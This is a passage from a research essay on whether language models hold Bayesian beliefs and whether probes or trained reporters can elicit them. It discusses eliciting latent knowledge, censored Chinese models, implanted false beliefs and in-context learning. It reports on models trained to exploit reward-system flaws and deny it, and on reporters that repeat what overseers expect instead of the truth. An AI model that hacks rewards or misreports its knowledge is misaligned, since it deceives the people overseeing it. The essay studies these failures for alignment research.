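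|---|---|---|---|
| The report | Careful sources repeat this false claim 61% of the time instead of 5% | 64% | About 0% |
| The weights on sources | The careless source's weight rises from 10% to 69% | 64% | About 0% |
| The belief | The probability that the myth is true rises from about 0% to 62% | 64% | 62% |

The outputs are the same whether training changed the report, the weights or the belief. In the first two cases, a perfect probe for the myth's truth would show a mismatch with the model's answers. If training changed the belief, the probe would match the answers, and there might be nothing else in the model that contradicts them.

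There is good evidence that later training can shift the weights. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic, 2026) treats each training example as evidence about what sort of character would give that response. A malicious character is more likely than an honest one to write insecure code, which on this account explains why models trained to write it sometimes also express a wish to harm people. If the training prompts ask for insecure code, writing it is no longer a sign of malice, and the model does not become broadly malicious.

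In another of their examples, a model trained to use archaic names for birds also wrongly stated that the United States has 38 states. If training had made a nineteenth-century speaker more probable, the model would answer this way without having lost the correct number.

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) fits this account. Directions for character traits extracted early in pretraining could still steer the finished model, so later training seems to reuse characters that pretraining had formed. But the updating that Marks and colleagues describe happens in the network's weights over many examples, so although it resembles Bayes' rule, it isn't evidence for belief states in the activations. Marks and colleagues are also unsure how much of a model's behaviour the account covers, and Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a shorter post on the same idea, raises the concern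 that longer and more intensive later training could make models less like personas.

Training can also change what a model represents as true. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 invented documents that supported a false claim, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. One such claim was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, rather than the actual 350°F. The model then used the false temperature in related tasks and defended it in arguments. A standard truth probe classified most of the implanted claims as true and the correct alternatives as false. The main exceptions were absurd claims, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

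A stricter test on a smaller model used 20 implanted false claims and 20 implanted true ones. Probes were trained to tell the false claims from the true ones, and each was tested on a subject left out of its training. They caught most of the false claims but missed the most plausible ones, including every claim about events after the model's original training data ended. Even when a probe flags a false claim, the model may not disbelieve it, because the probe could be detecting something odd about the invented documents. Building such a probe also requires implanted claims that the researcher already knows to be false.

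Slocum and colleagues used documents rather than rewards, so their experiment shows that beliefs can change, but not how often reward training changes them. It may often be easier to change what a model says than what it believes, since many other predictions can depend on a belief. But if training also rewards answers consistent with the myth on many related questions, changing the belief could become the simplest solution.

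### Models that know better than they answer

Probes have the best chance of working on a model that learned the truth in pretraining and then learned to answer differently. Mallen and colleagues created early examples, called "quirky" models, by training language models to make systematic errors in certain contexts. Linear probes recovered correct answers from the activations even when the outputs were wrong, as Dietz, Wale and colleagues recount in *Split Personality Training* (2026).

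Because the researchers had added the errors themselves, the models probably still had the correct knowledge. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, argue that such artificial behaviour can be unusually easy to detect. They instead studied Chinese models trained by their developers to censor topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. These models often give false answers about the censored topics but occasionally give correct ones, so they must have some of the relevant knowledge.

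The researchers asked two Qwen3 models 90 questions and checked the answers against more than 1,500 facts. Over ten answers to each question, the smaller model's answers revealed 26% of the facts before training and 73% after training on examples of honesty unrelated to the censored topics. Since the examples did not contain these facts, the facts must already have been stored in the model. Training on ordinary chat data also made the answers more truthful, so some of the gain may have come from weakening the censorship.

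Another successful method changed who appeared to be answering. The researchers dropped the usual chat format and had the models continue a document that contrasted a censored "Chinese AI" with an "Unbiased AI". The models gave much more accurate information when answering as the "Unbiased AI". This also worked on larger models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.5-397B. We would expect this if censorship had mainly changed how one character reports what the model knows.

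The models could also recognise their own falsehoods. When Casademunt and colleagues showed a censored model its own answer as if another model had written it, the censored model classified the answer as truthful or untruthful almost as accurately as an uncensored model did. A linear probe was about as accurate for the smaller model but less accurate for the 32-billion-parameter one. These scores exclude answers that were hard to label, and none of the methods for eliciting honest answers removed every falsehood.

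The probe's training data makes its success harder to interpret. In each pair, the model gave the same true answer, such as that the blue whale is the largest mammal, once after being told to be accurate and once after being told to be inaccurate. Since the answer never changed, the probe had to learn something about the instruction's effect, perhaps whether the model was playing an honest speaker. That would be useful for detecting lies, but the probe would be detecting a belief about the source rather than about Tiananmen Square.

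Dietz and colleagues tried to make the model itself report the mismatch. They trained a small set of extra weights that stay off while the model answers a user and are switched on when it reviews that answer. Their main test used a version of Llama-3.3-70B that other researchers had trained to exploit invented flaws in its reward system and to deny doing so. When asked to review its own answers, this model never admitted to exploiting a flaw. With the extra weights on, it correctly classified 96% of a set of answers, half of which exploited a flaw.

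Much of the evidence was visible in the text, since an ordinary Llama model that only read the answers scored 72%. The remaining 24 points don't measure hidden knowledge, because the ordinary model had no training as a reviewer. The researchers trained each version only once and reported the best of two to four prompts.

To estimate the contribution of hidden knowledge, Dietz and colleagues ran a separate test on a smaller model, Gemma-3-12B. The model wrote some answers after a prompt designed to encourage misbehaviour and others after a neutral prompt. Swapping the prompts after the answers had been written lowered the reviewer's accuracy by 9.2 percentage points. The drop was 4.5 points when the reviewer had trained on another model's answers and so had no memory of its own intentions to draw on. The researchers attribute the 4.7-point difference to the model's knowledge of its own reasoning,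 but call this estimate approximate.

The written reviews are more persuasive because some named the specific invented flaw, such as a preference for answers that mention a country's population. A reader who knew nothing of the flaws could not have done that. But even if a model has information about its habit, it may have none about whether the habit caused a particular answer.

The method did badly at detecting made-up statistics unless the training covered them. Dietz and colleagues suggest that a model may invent a figure without representing it as false. This makes sense because a text predictor can forecast that a percentage comes next without holding any belief about the quantity, in which case a probe or a reviewer would have no hidden belief to find.

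These experiments test whether a model has information that its answers leave out. None compares the model's activations with a correct posterior, so a model could pass them all without being Bayesian internally.

### Representing without believing

A network can represent many things that it does not believe. To predict a burglary story, a model may need to represent what the thief expects, what the guard thinks happened and what the police will wrongly conclude. It may also form a rough first estimate that later layers correct. A probe may learn to read one of these representations instead of the model's own belief if both give the same answers to the probe's training questions.

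The conjecture offers a partial answer, because a belief state represents someone else's opinion and the fact it concerns as different variables. Suppose the model gives a 95% probability to "the guard thinks the painting is on the wall" and a 10% probability to "the painting is on the wall". Raising the probability that the painting is on the wall should change what the model expects the owner to find, the insurer to pay and the thief to have in his van. Raising only the probability that the guard thinks it is there should mainly change what the model expects the guard to say and do.

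The probability for the painting and the opinion attributed to the guard should also respond to different evidence. If the text reveals something the guard did not see, only the probability should change. Steele and colleagues ran a simple version of this test on Qwen2.5-7B's outputs. In the test, two people paint a cup and Carol sees only one of them. Changing which one she sees changed the model's answer about her belief 99% of the time. Applying the test to a probe would show whether it reads the fact or somebody's opinion, provided that the researcher knows something the other observer doesn't. A human simulator, which answers as a human with limited evidence would, is harder to detect because the researcher may not know anything that the simulated human doesn't.

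These tests still don't distinguish a model's beliefs about the real world from its beliefs about the world of the text. In a detective novel, the model's estimate of the butler's guilt affects many later forecasts and changes with every clue, yet the model need not believe that the butler exists. When Slocum and colleagues asserted a false claim in the prompt, the standard truth probe usually classified it as true, although the models often gave the claim up when challenged. A belief about the world should survive a change of context, so researchers need to check a probe's reading in several unrelated texts, including some that give the model no reason to go along with the claim.

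The conjecture also allows a network to hold several versions of the same belief, such as an accurate posterior in one layer and a cruder estimate of the same quantity in another. On easy questions, a probe would give the same reading for both.

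## Would Bayesian internals make ELK tractable?

Bayesian internals would make eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) easier but wouldn't solve it. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, the report that introduced the problem, already assumes a predictor that reasons by Bayesian inference and still finds no training method that guarantees honest answers. The main gain would come from reading the posterior, which training could then use along with the model's answers. People would still have to work out which of the model's variables correspond to their own.

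### The SmartVault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes an imaginary building called the SmartVault that protects a diamond. An AI system operates the building's many sensors and mechanical devices. The core of the system is a predictor that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches through many sequences and carries out the one whose predicted video looks best to people.

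Some of these sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One of them might let a robber take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the lens. The predicted video would still appear to show the diamond, so the search could choose that sequence. Extra cameras would help only until the search found a sequence that faked their footage too.

But the predictor must have taken the tampering into account, or it could not have predicted what the camera would show afterwards. Christiano and colleagues therefore propose adding a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can train the reporter on cases they understand, such as those where a weaker AI runs the vault, but they can only hope that it also answers honestly about cases they don't understand.

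To test this hope, the report supposes that the predictor uses a Bayes net. This is a set of variables connected by arrows, with a table for each variable that lists the probabilities of its values given the variables pointing to it. The footage and the actions fix some of the variables. The predictor computes a joint posterior over all the others and uses it to predict the rest of the video. The output, encoding and computation claims from earlier are all true by assumption. People have their own Bayes net, which may use different variables.

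Christiano and colleagues expect real predictors to be messier than this, and think the messiness would, if anything, make honest reporters harder to train.

### Two reporters that agree in training

Suppose a plan exploits an obscure electrical fault that lets robbers feed the camera a recording. The predictor models the fault and assigns a probability of 0.95 to "diamond gone, camera faked" and 0.05 to "diamond present". Both would produce the same video, so the video is not evidence for either.

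A person who doesn't know about the fault might start with a 98% chance that the diamond stays, 1.9% for a theft in plain view and 0.1% for a theft hidden by a perfect fake. The video rules out the theft in plain view, so the person's probability that the diamond is present becomes

0.98 / (0.98 + 0.001) = 99.9%

A direct translator takes the predictor's posterior, puts it into human terms and answers that the diamond is gone. A human simulator takes only the actions and the predicted video, works out what a person would conclude from them, and answers that the diamond is present. This table compares the probability each reporter gives to "diamond present" in four cases, only three of which people understand well enough to use in training:

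| Case | Used in training | Direct translator | Human simulator | Label a person would give |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quiet night | Yes | 99% | 99% | Present |
| A robber carries the diamond past the camera | Yes | 1% | 1% | Gone |
| A robber tapes a photo over the lens | Yes | 2% | 2% | Gone |
| Robbers exploit the electrical fault | No | 5% | 99.9% | Present |

The two reporters have the same loss on the training cases, so the data gives no reason to prefer either. Adding the last case with a person's label would make things worse because training would then favour the human simulator, whose loss on that case would be about 0.001 bits, compared with 4.3 bits for the direct translator.

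Cases like the last one may be rare among all possible plans, but the search will tend to find them. Suppose both reporters give a 97% chance of success to a plan that actually guards the diamond. A system that relies on the direct translator would rank this plan above the electrical fault (97% to 5%), while one that relies on the human simulator would rank the fault higher (99.9% to 97%).

### Better data and better penalties

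Christiano and colleagues consider a series of proposed training methods and look for a plausible case in which each would fail. They reject a method if they find one such case. They therefore found no method that is guaranteed to work, but a method they rejected might still work in practice.

Several of the proposals aim for better labels. For example, a person could operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the result. Someone who exploits one of a hundred known software vulnerabilities knows which one they used, while an observer may check the wrong ones. A reporter that simulated an ordinary observer would get such cases wrong. But training could instead produce a reporter that simulates an ideal observer who checks all hundred, and this reporter would still miss a vulnerability that nobody knows about.

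AI assistants could help people find such faults. However, training a network to predict something may take far less computation than training one to explain it. The report gives the example of predicting a protein's shape versus explaining why the protein takes that shape. The reporter could then simulate the best-informed people that the budget allows, and fail wherever the predictor has information they lack.

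A more radical proposal is for people to adopt whatever model of the world predicts best. That model may not contain a variable for "diamond" or "robber", in which case people could use it to label only the video. This is an ontology mismatch. For example, a predictor might represent atoms where people think of solid objects. Christiano and colleagues worry more about mismatches that have no simple description, where the predictor's variables are neither more detailed nor more abstract than ours.

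Other proposals keep the labels and penalise the human simulator for how it works:

- **Complexity.** A human simulator has to contain a model of human reasoning, while a direct translator needs only a dictionary between two sets of variables. But the dictionary may grow with the predictor, and the model of human reasoning doesn't, so for a large enough predictor the human simulator could be simpler.
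- **Computation time.** The direct translator can reuse inference that the predictor has already done, while the human simulator has to do its own. This advantage comes directly from the assumption of Bayesian internals. It disappears if the training questions are so easy that simulating a person is cheap.
- **Reliance on the predicted video.** The predictor computes the video last, so a reporter that waits for it is suspect. But suppose a robber fakes the camera feed first and steals the diamond later, and only if nobody can notice. Once the fake is in place, it is settled that people will think the diamond is safe, while its actual fate is still open. A reporter that says "present" as soon as either the diamond is safe or people will believe it is can answer sooner than an honest one.
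- **Inconsistency.** Two nearly identical robberies may differ only in whether the robber makes a visible slip, and a human simulator will report only one of them. A reporter could learn to avoid such contradictions without becoming honest, though Christiano and colleagues are unsure how much computation this would take.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes penalties on computation as more promising than attempts at better data, and leaves open the possibility of a dataset on which direct translation would be fast enough for such a penalty to favor it. In 2021 Christiano estimated perhaps a 50% chance that ELK has a solution that works in every case.

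### An impossibility theorem and its scope

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turn part of this argument into a proof. They use causal influence diagrams, which are Bayes nets with two extra kinds of variable, for an agent's decisions and its reward. Arrows into a decision show what the agent can observe when making it. Here the decision is an answer to a question about some variable Y, and an evaluator, who may be a person, rewards the answer if it matches the evaluator's own best guess.

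If the agent observes o, the answer y is honest when

P(Y = y | o) ≥ P(Y = ŷ | o) for every other value ŷ

where P is the probability under the agent's own model of the world. An honest answer can be false. For example, a football referee who trusts a linesman with a 99% success rate is still honest when repeating one of the linesman's rare mistakes. In terms of the conjecture, the honest answer is the most probable value in the agent's posterior, which in the electrical-fault case is "gone". The definition covers plain assertions, so it makes no distinction between an agent that is 51% sure and one that is 95% sure.

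If an agent is capable enough and its observations determine the answer, its honest answers are true. Rewarding true answers would therefore be a sensible way to train for honesty if the evaluator could always recognise them. Two theorems describe what happens when the evaluator can't.

Theorem 5.1 covers an evaluator who makes learnable mistakes during training, which means that the agent's best guess about the verdict sometimes differs from its best guess about the truth. Every agent that earns the most reward possible is then dishonest, because it gives the answer the evaluator expects. (The proof needs some technical conditions, such as that the answer affects nothing but the reward.)

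Suppose an engineer grades answers about whether code is correct, and misses a certain kind of bug 80% of the time. An agent is 95% sure that a program has this bug, and the program is otherwise fine. The chance that the engineer will consider the program correct is

0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 1 = 81%

so "correct" earns more reward on average. If the engineer instead made random mistakes 10% of the time, the chance would be 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 14%, and the honest answer would earn more. Random errors are therefore much less harmful than predictable ones.

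Theorem 5.2 covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. A training method that selects agents only by how well they do in training may produce one that simulates the evaluator. The proof compares a reward for true answers with a reward for agreeing with the evaluator. The same behaviour maximises both rewards on the training cases, so an agent that pursues agreement can do as well as possible there and still give false answers where the evaluator is wrong. The theorem follows from a more general lemma about goals that are indistinguishable in training.

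The dishonest agent in this proof has a correct model of its environment. It could hold a perfect posterior over every variable and still report the evaluator's opinion, so accurate Bayesian beliefs do not prevent this failure.

The paper's title is broader than its result. Theorem 5.2 shows that a dishonest agent is possible, but not how likely one is. Real training finds some networks much more easily than others that perform equally well, though nobody has shown that it favours honest ones. The theorem also covers only feedback that depends on the agent's behaviour. Friedl and colleagues leave feedback based on the agent's internals to future work. They assume that people and the agent use the same variables, so ontology mismatch would be a further difficulty.

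### What a readable posterior would add

If researchers could read a network's posterior over the diamond's location, there would be a definite honest answer, which is whatever follows from that posterior, even if the network is mistaken. Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of what a model knows. They rely on informal signs, such as whether a feature of the model's computation tracks the fact in question and improves its predictions because it does.

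Researchers could then train the reporter on cases that no person can label correctly. In the electrical-fault case, they would score its answer against the posterior probability of 5% instead of a person's label of "present". If the diamond is present with a probability of 5%, the expected log loss is 0.29 bits for the direct translator and 9.5 bits for the human simulator. With the person's label, the human simulator's loss was lower by more than four bits.

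Theorem 5.2 would not rule out this method, since the feedback no longer depends on behaviour alone. But the decoder that reads the posterior is now the evaluator, and if it makes predictable mistakes, the reasoning behind Theorem 5.1 applies to it. A decoder fitted to human labels could be reading the variable that represents what a person would conclude, and the reporter would learn to repeat that conclusion. The predictor's weights would also have to stay fixed, or training might change the predictor's belief instead of the reporter's answer.

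The remaining problem is to translate the predictor's variables into human ones. Christiano and colleagues describe a predictor that represents what is at every point in space, while people think in terms of places such as "inside the vault" or "in a robber's pack". Suppose the predictor assigns 5% to points on the pedestal, 60% to points in the pack and 35% to points in a van outside. The translator adds up the probabilities of the points in each human category, which gives 5% for "present" and 95% for "gone". Once someone has found the right categories, the same sums work for every new posterior.

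Such a translation may not exist for every human concept. People once explained outbreaks of disease by miasma, or bad air. If they asked a model that represents viruses whether there was miasma at a party where ten guests caught flu, the model's posterior would not settle what counts as an honest answer. Christiano and colleagues set such questions aside and want correct answers only to questions on which anyone who understood the events would agree, such as whether a diamond was stolen.

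### When two sets of variables can be translated

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when a translation is guaranteed to exist. They imagine two Bayesian agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observables, X₁ and X₂, but explain those observables with different latent variables. Alice wants to be sure that her latent variable, Λ, is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is. In ELK, Alice would be the human and Bob the predictor.

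The theorem uses two conditions:

- **Mediation:** once Λ is known, X₁ says nothing more about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy:** either observable alone is enough to work out Λ. In symbols, Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

A latent variable that satisfies both conditions is a natural latent. For example, let X₁ and X₂ be the detailed states of two regions some distance apart in a container of gas at equilibrium. Either region is enough to estimate the temperature very precisely, and once the temperature is known, the detailed state of one region provides almost no further information about the other. Temperature is therefore approximately a natural latent.

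The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob agree on the probabilities of X₁ and X₂, and that both of their latent variables satisfy mediation. Alice then has her guarantee if and only if her latent variable is natural.

The redundancy condition is sufficient for Bob's variable to contain Alice's because Bob's variable accounts for everything that connects X₁ and X₂. Alice's variable can be computed from either one, so it is part of what they share. The condition is also necessary because Bob could choose X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent variable, since each trivially satisfies mediation. Alice's variable must therefore be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone.

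The result also holds approximately. If Bob's variable violates mediation by at most a bits, and each observable alone leaves at most b bits of uncertainty about Alice's variable, then Bob's variable leaves at most a + 2b bits of uncertainty about Alice's. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a coin of unknown bias that is flipped 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times. Bob's variable is the bias, and Alice's is which side came up more often in the first batch. The second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about Alice's variable, so the theorem guarantees that the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits. Most of this uncertainty comes from coins that are almost fair.

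If a network's latent variables met these conditions, a human concept that was natural would have an exact or approximate counterpart among them, however strange the variables looked. That would address the worry about ontology mismatch. But the paper is purely mathematical, and nobody has yet shown that the conditions hold for the variables inside a trained network.

The assumption that both agents make the same predictions is awkward for ELK, because people consult a model when it predicts better than they do. But the agents need to agree only about the chosen observables, which could be familiar ones. The theorem also establishes that a translation exists, but not how to find it or how complicated it is. And since Bob may use X₁ itself as his latent variable, the theorem would apply even to a network that merely stored its input. It therefore provides no evidence that a network has worked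 out the value of a variable.

The SmartVault shows a more serious limit. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are the pictures from two cameras that always agree, and the person has the same starting probabilities as before, with a perfectly faked theft 0.1% of the time. Either camera leaves only 0.011 bits of uncertainty, on average, about whether the diamond is present. If the predictor's variables satisfy mediation exactly, the theorem guarantees a translation to within 0.023 bits. But a translation that only reports whether the cameras show a diamond easily meets that standard, even though it is wrong about every faked theft.

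In this example, "the cameras show a diamond" is an exact natural latent, while "the diamond is present" is only an approximate one. For these observables, the perfect guarantee therefore applies to the concept a human simulator would report. People would have to choose observables that no robber could fake all at once, and the example shows that they may not know which those are.

There may at least be a way to look for natural latents in data. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, a companion post, suggests searching for three variables, each of which mediates between the other two. This condition is looser than the theorem's, so the search is useful for translation only if finding a loose natural latent means that a strict one exists. The first proof of this had a fatal flaw, according to an update to the online version of *Natural Latents*. A new proof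 followed in August 2026.

### A reading that makes every answer true

Another objection, from logic, applies to the whole idea of translation: a great many translations can fit the same training answers. A reporter that translates has to assign words like "diamond" to parts of the predictor's internals, and training rewards it when the teacher's answers are true under that assignment. Suppose the predictor's internal state consists of ten yes-or-no variables, and the teacher labels 100 of the 1,024 possible states. A reading of "the diamond is present" assigns yes or no to every state, so 2⁹²⁴ different readings agree with all 100 labels.

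More labels would reduce this number, but the teacher's errors create another problem. If the teacher wrongly labels the electrical-fault case "present", a reading that makes that label correct will fit the labels better than the intended reading. The reporter could then translate the predictor's internals faithfully, without simulating anyone, and still use "diamond" to mean anything that looks like a diamond on camera.

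A reading should have to fit the structure of the internals as well as the teacher's answers, and Bayesian internals have a lot of structure to fit. Where people understand the evidence, updating the predictor's belief and then translating it should give the same result as translating it first and then updating in human terms. A good reading should also use the same simple sums for every question. An arbitrary reading out of the 2⁹²⁴ would almost certainly fail these tests.

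Researchers could also train the reporter to imitate experts who study the predictor's internals, instead of people who watch the vault. Or they could follow each variable from the point in training where it first appears, when the network is simpler and the variable's meaning may be easier to establish. Christiano and colleagues hope that the right correspondence might "click into place" once people found it, but they have no procedure for confirming that it is right.

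These requirements work well against scrambled readings but less well against the reading that matters most in ELK, "a person would think the diamond is present." That reading is itself a variable, like the guard's opinion about the painting, so it can fit the structure too. As with the guard, researchers could rule it out only with evidence that they understand and the simulated person lacks. They have no such evidence in the electrical-fault case.

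## Would Bayesian internals predict behaviour on unfamiliar inputs?

A researcher who knows that a network updates by Bayes' rule would still need to know which hypotheses it uses, and what probability it assigns to each before seeing any evidence, to predict what it does on unfamiliar inputs. With that information, the researcher could calculate the network's forecasts. For a system that chooses actions, the researcher would also need to know its goals.

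### Twenty heads in a row

Suppose developers train two predictors on sequences of coin flips. Each sequence comes from a single coin that lands heads either 40% or 60% of the time, with both rates equally likely. One predictor holds a posterior over the two rates. The other estimates the chance of heads as (h + 1)/(n + 2), where h is the number of heads in the n flips so far.

| Flips so far | Forecast of heads from the two-coin posterior | Forecast of heads from the frequency formula |
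|---|---|---|
| 6 heads, 4 tails | 54% | 58% |
| 60 heads, 40 tails | 60% | 60% |
| 20 heads, no tails | 60% | 95% |

The forecasts nearly agree on long, typical sequences, but they differ widely after 20 heads in a row, because none of the two-coin predictor's hypotheses gives heads a probability above 60%.

Low loss on common inputs doesn't determine which forecast a network will give in the strange case. Only about one training sequence in 55,000 starts with 20 heads. A network could follow the two-coin posterior everywhere else but use the frequency formula for the flip after such a start. Its forecast for that flip would be worse by 0.85 bits on average, but this would add only 0.000016 bits to its average loss per sequence, which is too little to notice in a training curve.

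Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 60% coin by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5, so the two-coin posterior depends only on how many more heads than tails there have been. It is the same after 20 straight heads as after 60 heads and 40 tails. A researcher who had established that a network computes its forecasts from this posterior could therefore predict its response to the 20 straight heads from its response to the more ordinary sequence.

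To predict behaviour on unfamiliar inputs from Bayesian internals, researchers would have to establish that the network uses the same procedure on those inputs as on familiar ones. One of the transformers that Agarwal and colleagues trained came close to the exact posterior at familiar lengths but went badly wrong on longer sequences. The prediction is also useful only in advance, since anyone who has the unfamiliar input and can run the network on it can look at the output.

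Both predictors in this example are Bayesian. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) uses a similar coin task to illustrate that an observer can start out considering every chance of heads between 0 and 1 equally likely. After h heads in n flips, the average of that observer's posterior is (h + 1)/(n + 2). So knowing that a network is Bayesian would not be enough to determine whether it will predict 60% or 95%.

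Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, compared two such priors by training one small transformer on coins that land heads 20% or 80% of the time, and another on coins whose chance of heads could be anything. On sequences of 256 flips from the 20% and 80% coins, the first network's total loss was 2.293 bits lower than the second's. For exact Bayesian calculations with the same two priors, the difference was 2.290 bits. Each network had evidently learned its own prior, yet their losses differed by less than 0.01 bits per flip.

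### Where the hypotheses run out

Evidence changes the weights that a Bayesian forecast gives to its hypotheses, but it can't give weight to a hypothesis that started with none. A few hypotheses dominate the forecast on familiar inputs, but every hypothesis fits unfamiliar inputs badly, and one that previously had little weight can become dominant.

Suppose one training sequence in 10,000 came from a double-headed coin. A single tail rules this coin out, so on almost every sequence it makes no difference to the forecast. After 20 straight heads, however, the double-headed coin has 85% of the posterior probability, which raises the forecast of heads to 94% from the 60% it would be without that coin. A researcher who had mapped the network's beliefs on ordinary sequences might never have come across the hypothesis responsible for this change.

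If an input has zero probability under every hypothesis, Bayes' rule is undefined. For example, the Zero-One-Random process, which repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit, never produces three 0s in a row. After two 0s, an observer is certain that a 1 comes next. If a third 0 arrives, the update rule divides zero by zero. Riechers and colleagues therefore define belief states only for sequences with positive probability. A trained network will still output something after three 0s, but the theory doesn't constrain that output.

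One of their experiments suggests what might fill the gap. Half of the training texts contained "Mr. Dursley" among filler words, and the other half contained "Mr. Wonka". Once the trained network had seen one of the names, it confidently predicted the same name after the next "Mr." It could have done this by inferring which kind of text it was reading, or by using an induction head, an attention head that finds the last occurrence of a word and copies what followed it. Both methods make the same predictions on the training texts.

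Now suppose a text mentions "Mr. Smith". Neither kind of training text could contain that name, so the posterior is undefined, but an induction head would still predict "Smith" after the next "Mr." Riechers and colleagues expect networks to generalise this way but left the test for later work. Simplex concludes more broadly that the training data largely determine a network's behaviour on inputs like those it trained on, and that its architecture also matters on other inputs.

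### Learning from the prompt

A language model can often learn a task from a few examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. Riechers and colleagues explain it as inference about the text's source, in which the examples are evidence about what kind of text this is and the model's forecasts improve as its uncertainty falls.

On this account, a model's response to a prompt depends on everything else it trained on. Riechers and colleagues trained transformers on sets of coins with evenly spaced chances of heads, then tested them on a fair coin. With coins of 25%, 50% and 75%, the best forecast of heads before any flips is 50%, and the expected loss is 1 bit. If the first flip is heads, the forecast rises to 58% and the expected loss on the fair coin rises to 1.02 bits. With a very large set of coins, the same flip raises the forecast to 67%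 and the expected loss to 1.08 bits, because the set includes more heavily biased coins. The transformers showed this temporary rise in loss, and those trained on more coins took longer to identify the fair one.

The fair coin was in the training set, so this test shows only that the account works on familiar sources. Feder and Urbanke also tested an unfamiliar source. In their main task, two independent processes each emit one of eight symbols, and a fixed code turns every pair of symbols into one of 64 tokens. After training, they scrambled the code. The transformer still decoded each token into its original pair, but the symbols in those pairs were no longer independent, so none of its learned hypotheses could fit.

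A Bayesian with the same hypotheses never recovers from this, because it can only look for the best pair of independent processes. In one version of the test, theory predicted that the extra loss would settle at 2.237 bits per token. After 1,024 tokens, it was 2.299 bits for the exact Bayesian calculation and 2.309 for the transformer. In an easier version, the two figures were 1.039 and 1.040. These are good predictions for inputs unlike anything in training, and making them required only knowledge of the process that generated the training data, not access to the network's activations.

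Another test changed the rules of one or both processes after 256 tokens. A Bayesian who assumes that rules never change goes on giving weight to the outdated evidence, and changing both processes should cost it twice as much as changing one. By the end of the sequence, this implied an extra loss of 0.345 bits, and the transformer's was 0.350. (Any predictor that handles the two processes separately and in the same way would show this doubling.)

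Feder and Urbanke suggest that language models should adapt to a change just as slowly. But when Sarfati and colleagues changed the average of the list of numbers they gave Llama, it adapted quickly, as a Bayesian who expected changes would. The speed of adaptation therefore depends on the prior, which the researchers had chosen for the small transformers but could only guess from behaviour for Llama.

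Aswadi and colleagues tried to recover the prior from a network's outputs. They let the network continue a sequence of coin flips many times and recorded the share of heads in each completed sequence. If the network's forecasts don't depend on the order of the flips, these shares are approximately samples from its posterior, or from its prior if the prompt was empty. The method worked well for a network trained on coins of every kind.

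Aswadi and colleagues also trained networks on only eight tasks and gave them prompts from new ones. In one experiment, each task was an urn with its own mix of coloured balls. When the network was given draws from an unfamiliar urn, its posterior still resembled the correct posterior over the eight urns it had been trained on, much as the two-coin predictor goes on choosing between its two coins after 20 heads. In another experiment, the tasks were linear equations with random noise, and on new equations the beliefs recovered from the network matched neither of the posteriors calculated for comparison. The researchers don't know whether the network really departed from both or the method's assumptions failed. Nobody has shown that the method works on language models.

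### Memorising and generalising

In the coin example, the two-coin predictor has memorised the coins it trained on, while the frequency formula generalises to any coin. Training determines which kind of predictor a network becomes. In 2023 Raventós and colleagues found that transformers trained on a small number of tasks behaved as if only those tasks existed. With enough training tasks, they behaved as if any task of that kind were possible, even though memorising would have given a lower training loss.

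Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, worked out when each outcome should occur. They treat training itself as a contest between the memorising and the generalising predictor, with log-odds in favour of memorising of

η = γN^(1−α)ΔL − C

N is the number of training steps, and ΔL is how much memorising lowers the average training loss. C is a penalty for the extra complexity of the memorising predictor, which must store every task. Wurgaft and colleagues estimated complexity by compressing the code and data each predictor needs. The network's forecast should then be a weighted average of the two predictors' forecasts, with the memorising predictor given a weight of 1/(1 + e^(−η)).

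Early in training N is small, so the complexity penalty dominates and the network generalises. As training continues, the first term grows and the network eventually memorises. With more tasks, the penalty is larger and the network switches to memorising later. The penalty seems to be smaller for wider networks, so they memorise more readily.

After fitting only three constants, including α and γ, the researchers could predict the outputs of transformers at many stages of training and with many numbers of tasks. The average R² for linear equations was 0.97. This is a problem for anyone who tests a model's behaviour on new tasks, because the model may pass at one stage and fail after further training, even as its training loss keeps improving.

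However, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted their equation to the kind of sequences that the networks had trained on, and they name unfamiliar sequences as the next step. The coin example shows why the fit might not carry over. Suppose training has left a network with equal weights on the two-coin posterior and the frequency formula. If those weights stay fixed, as they do in the equation, the network's forecast after 20 heads is the average of 60% and 95%, about 78%. But if the network also updates the weights during the sequence, it will forecast 95%, because a run of 20 heads is about 2,600 times likelier when every kind of coin is possible than when only two are. On typical long sequences, fixed and updated weights give almost the same forecast.

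A network might also use different mechanisms for familiar and unfamiliar tasks. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, distinguish recognising a task seen in training from adapting to a new one. Their small transformers showed Bayesian behaviour on familiar tasks by averaging internal vectors that represented the training tasks. Finding such an average would show a researcher how the network recognises tasks, but not necessarily how it adapts to new ones.

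### An inference missing from training

The experiments so far varied the tasks. In *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) instead removed one step of reasoning from training and tested whether networks could perform it.

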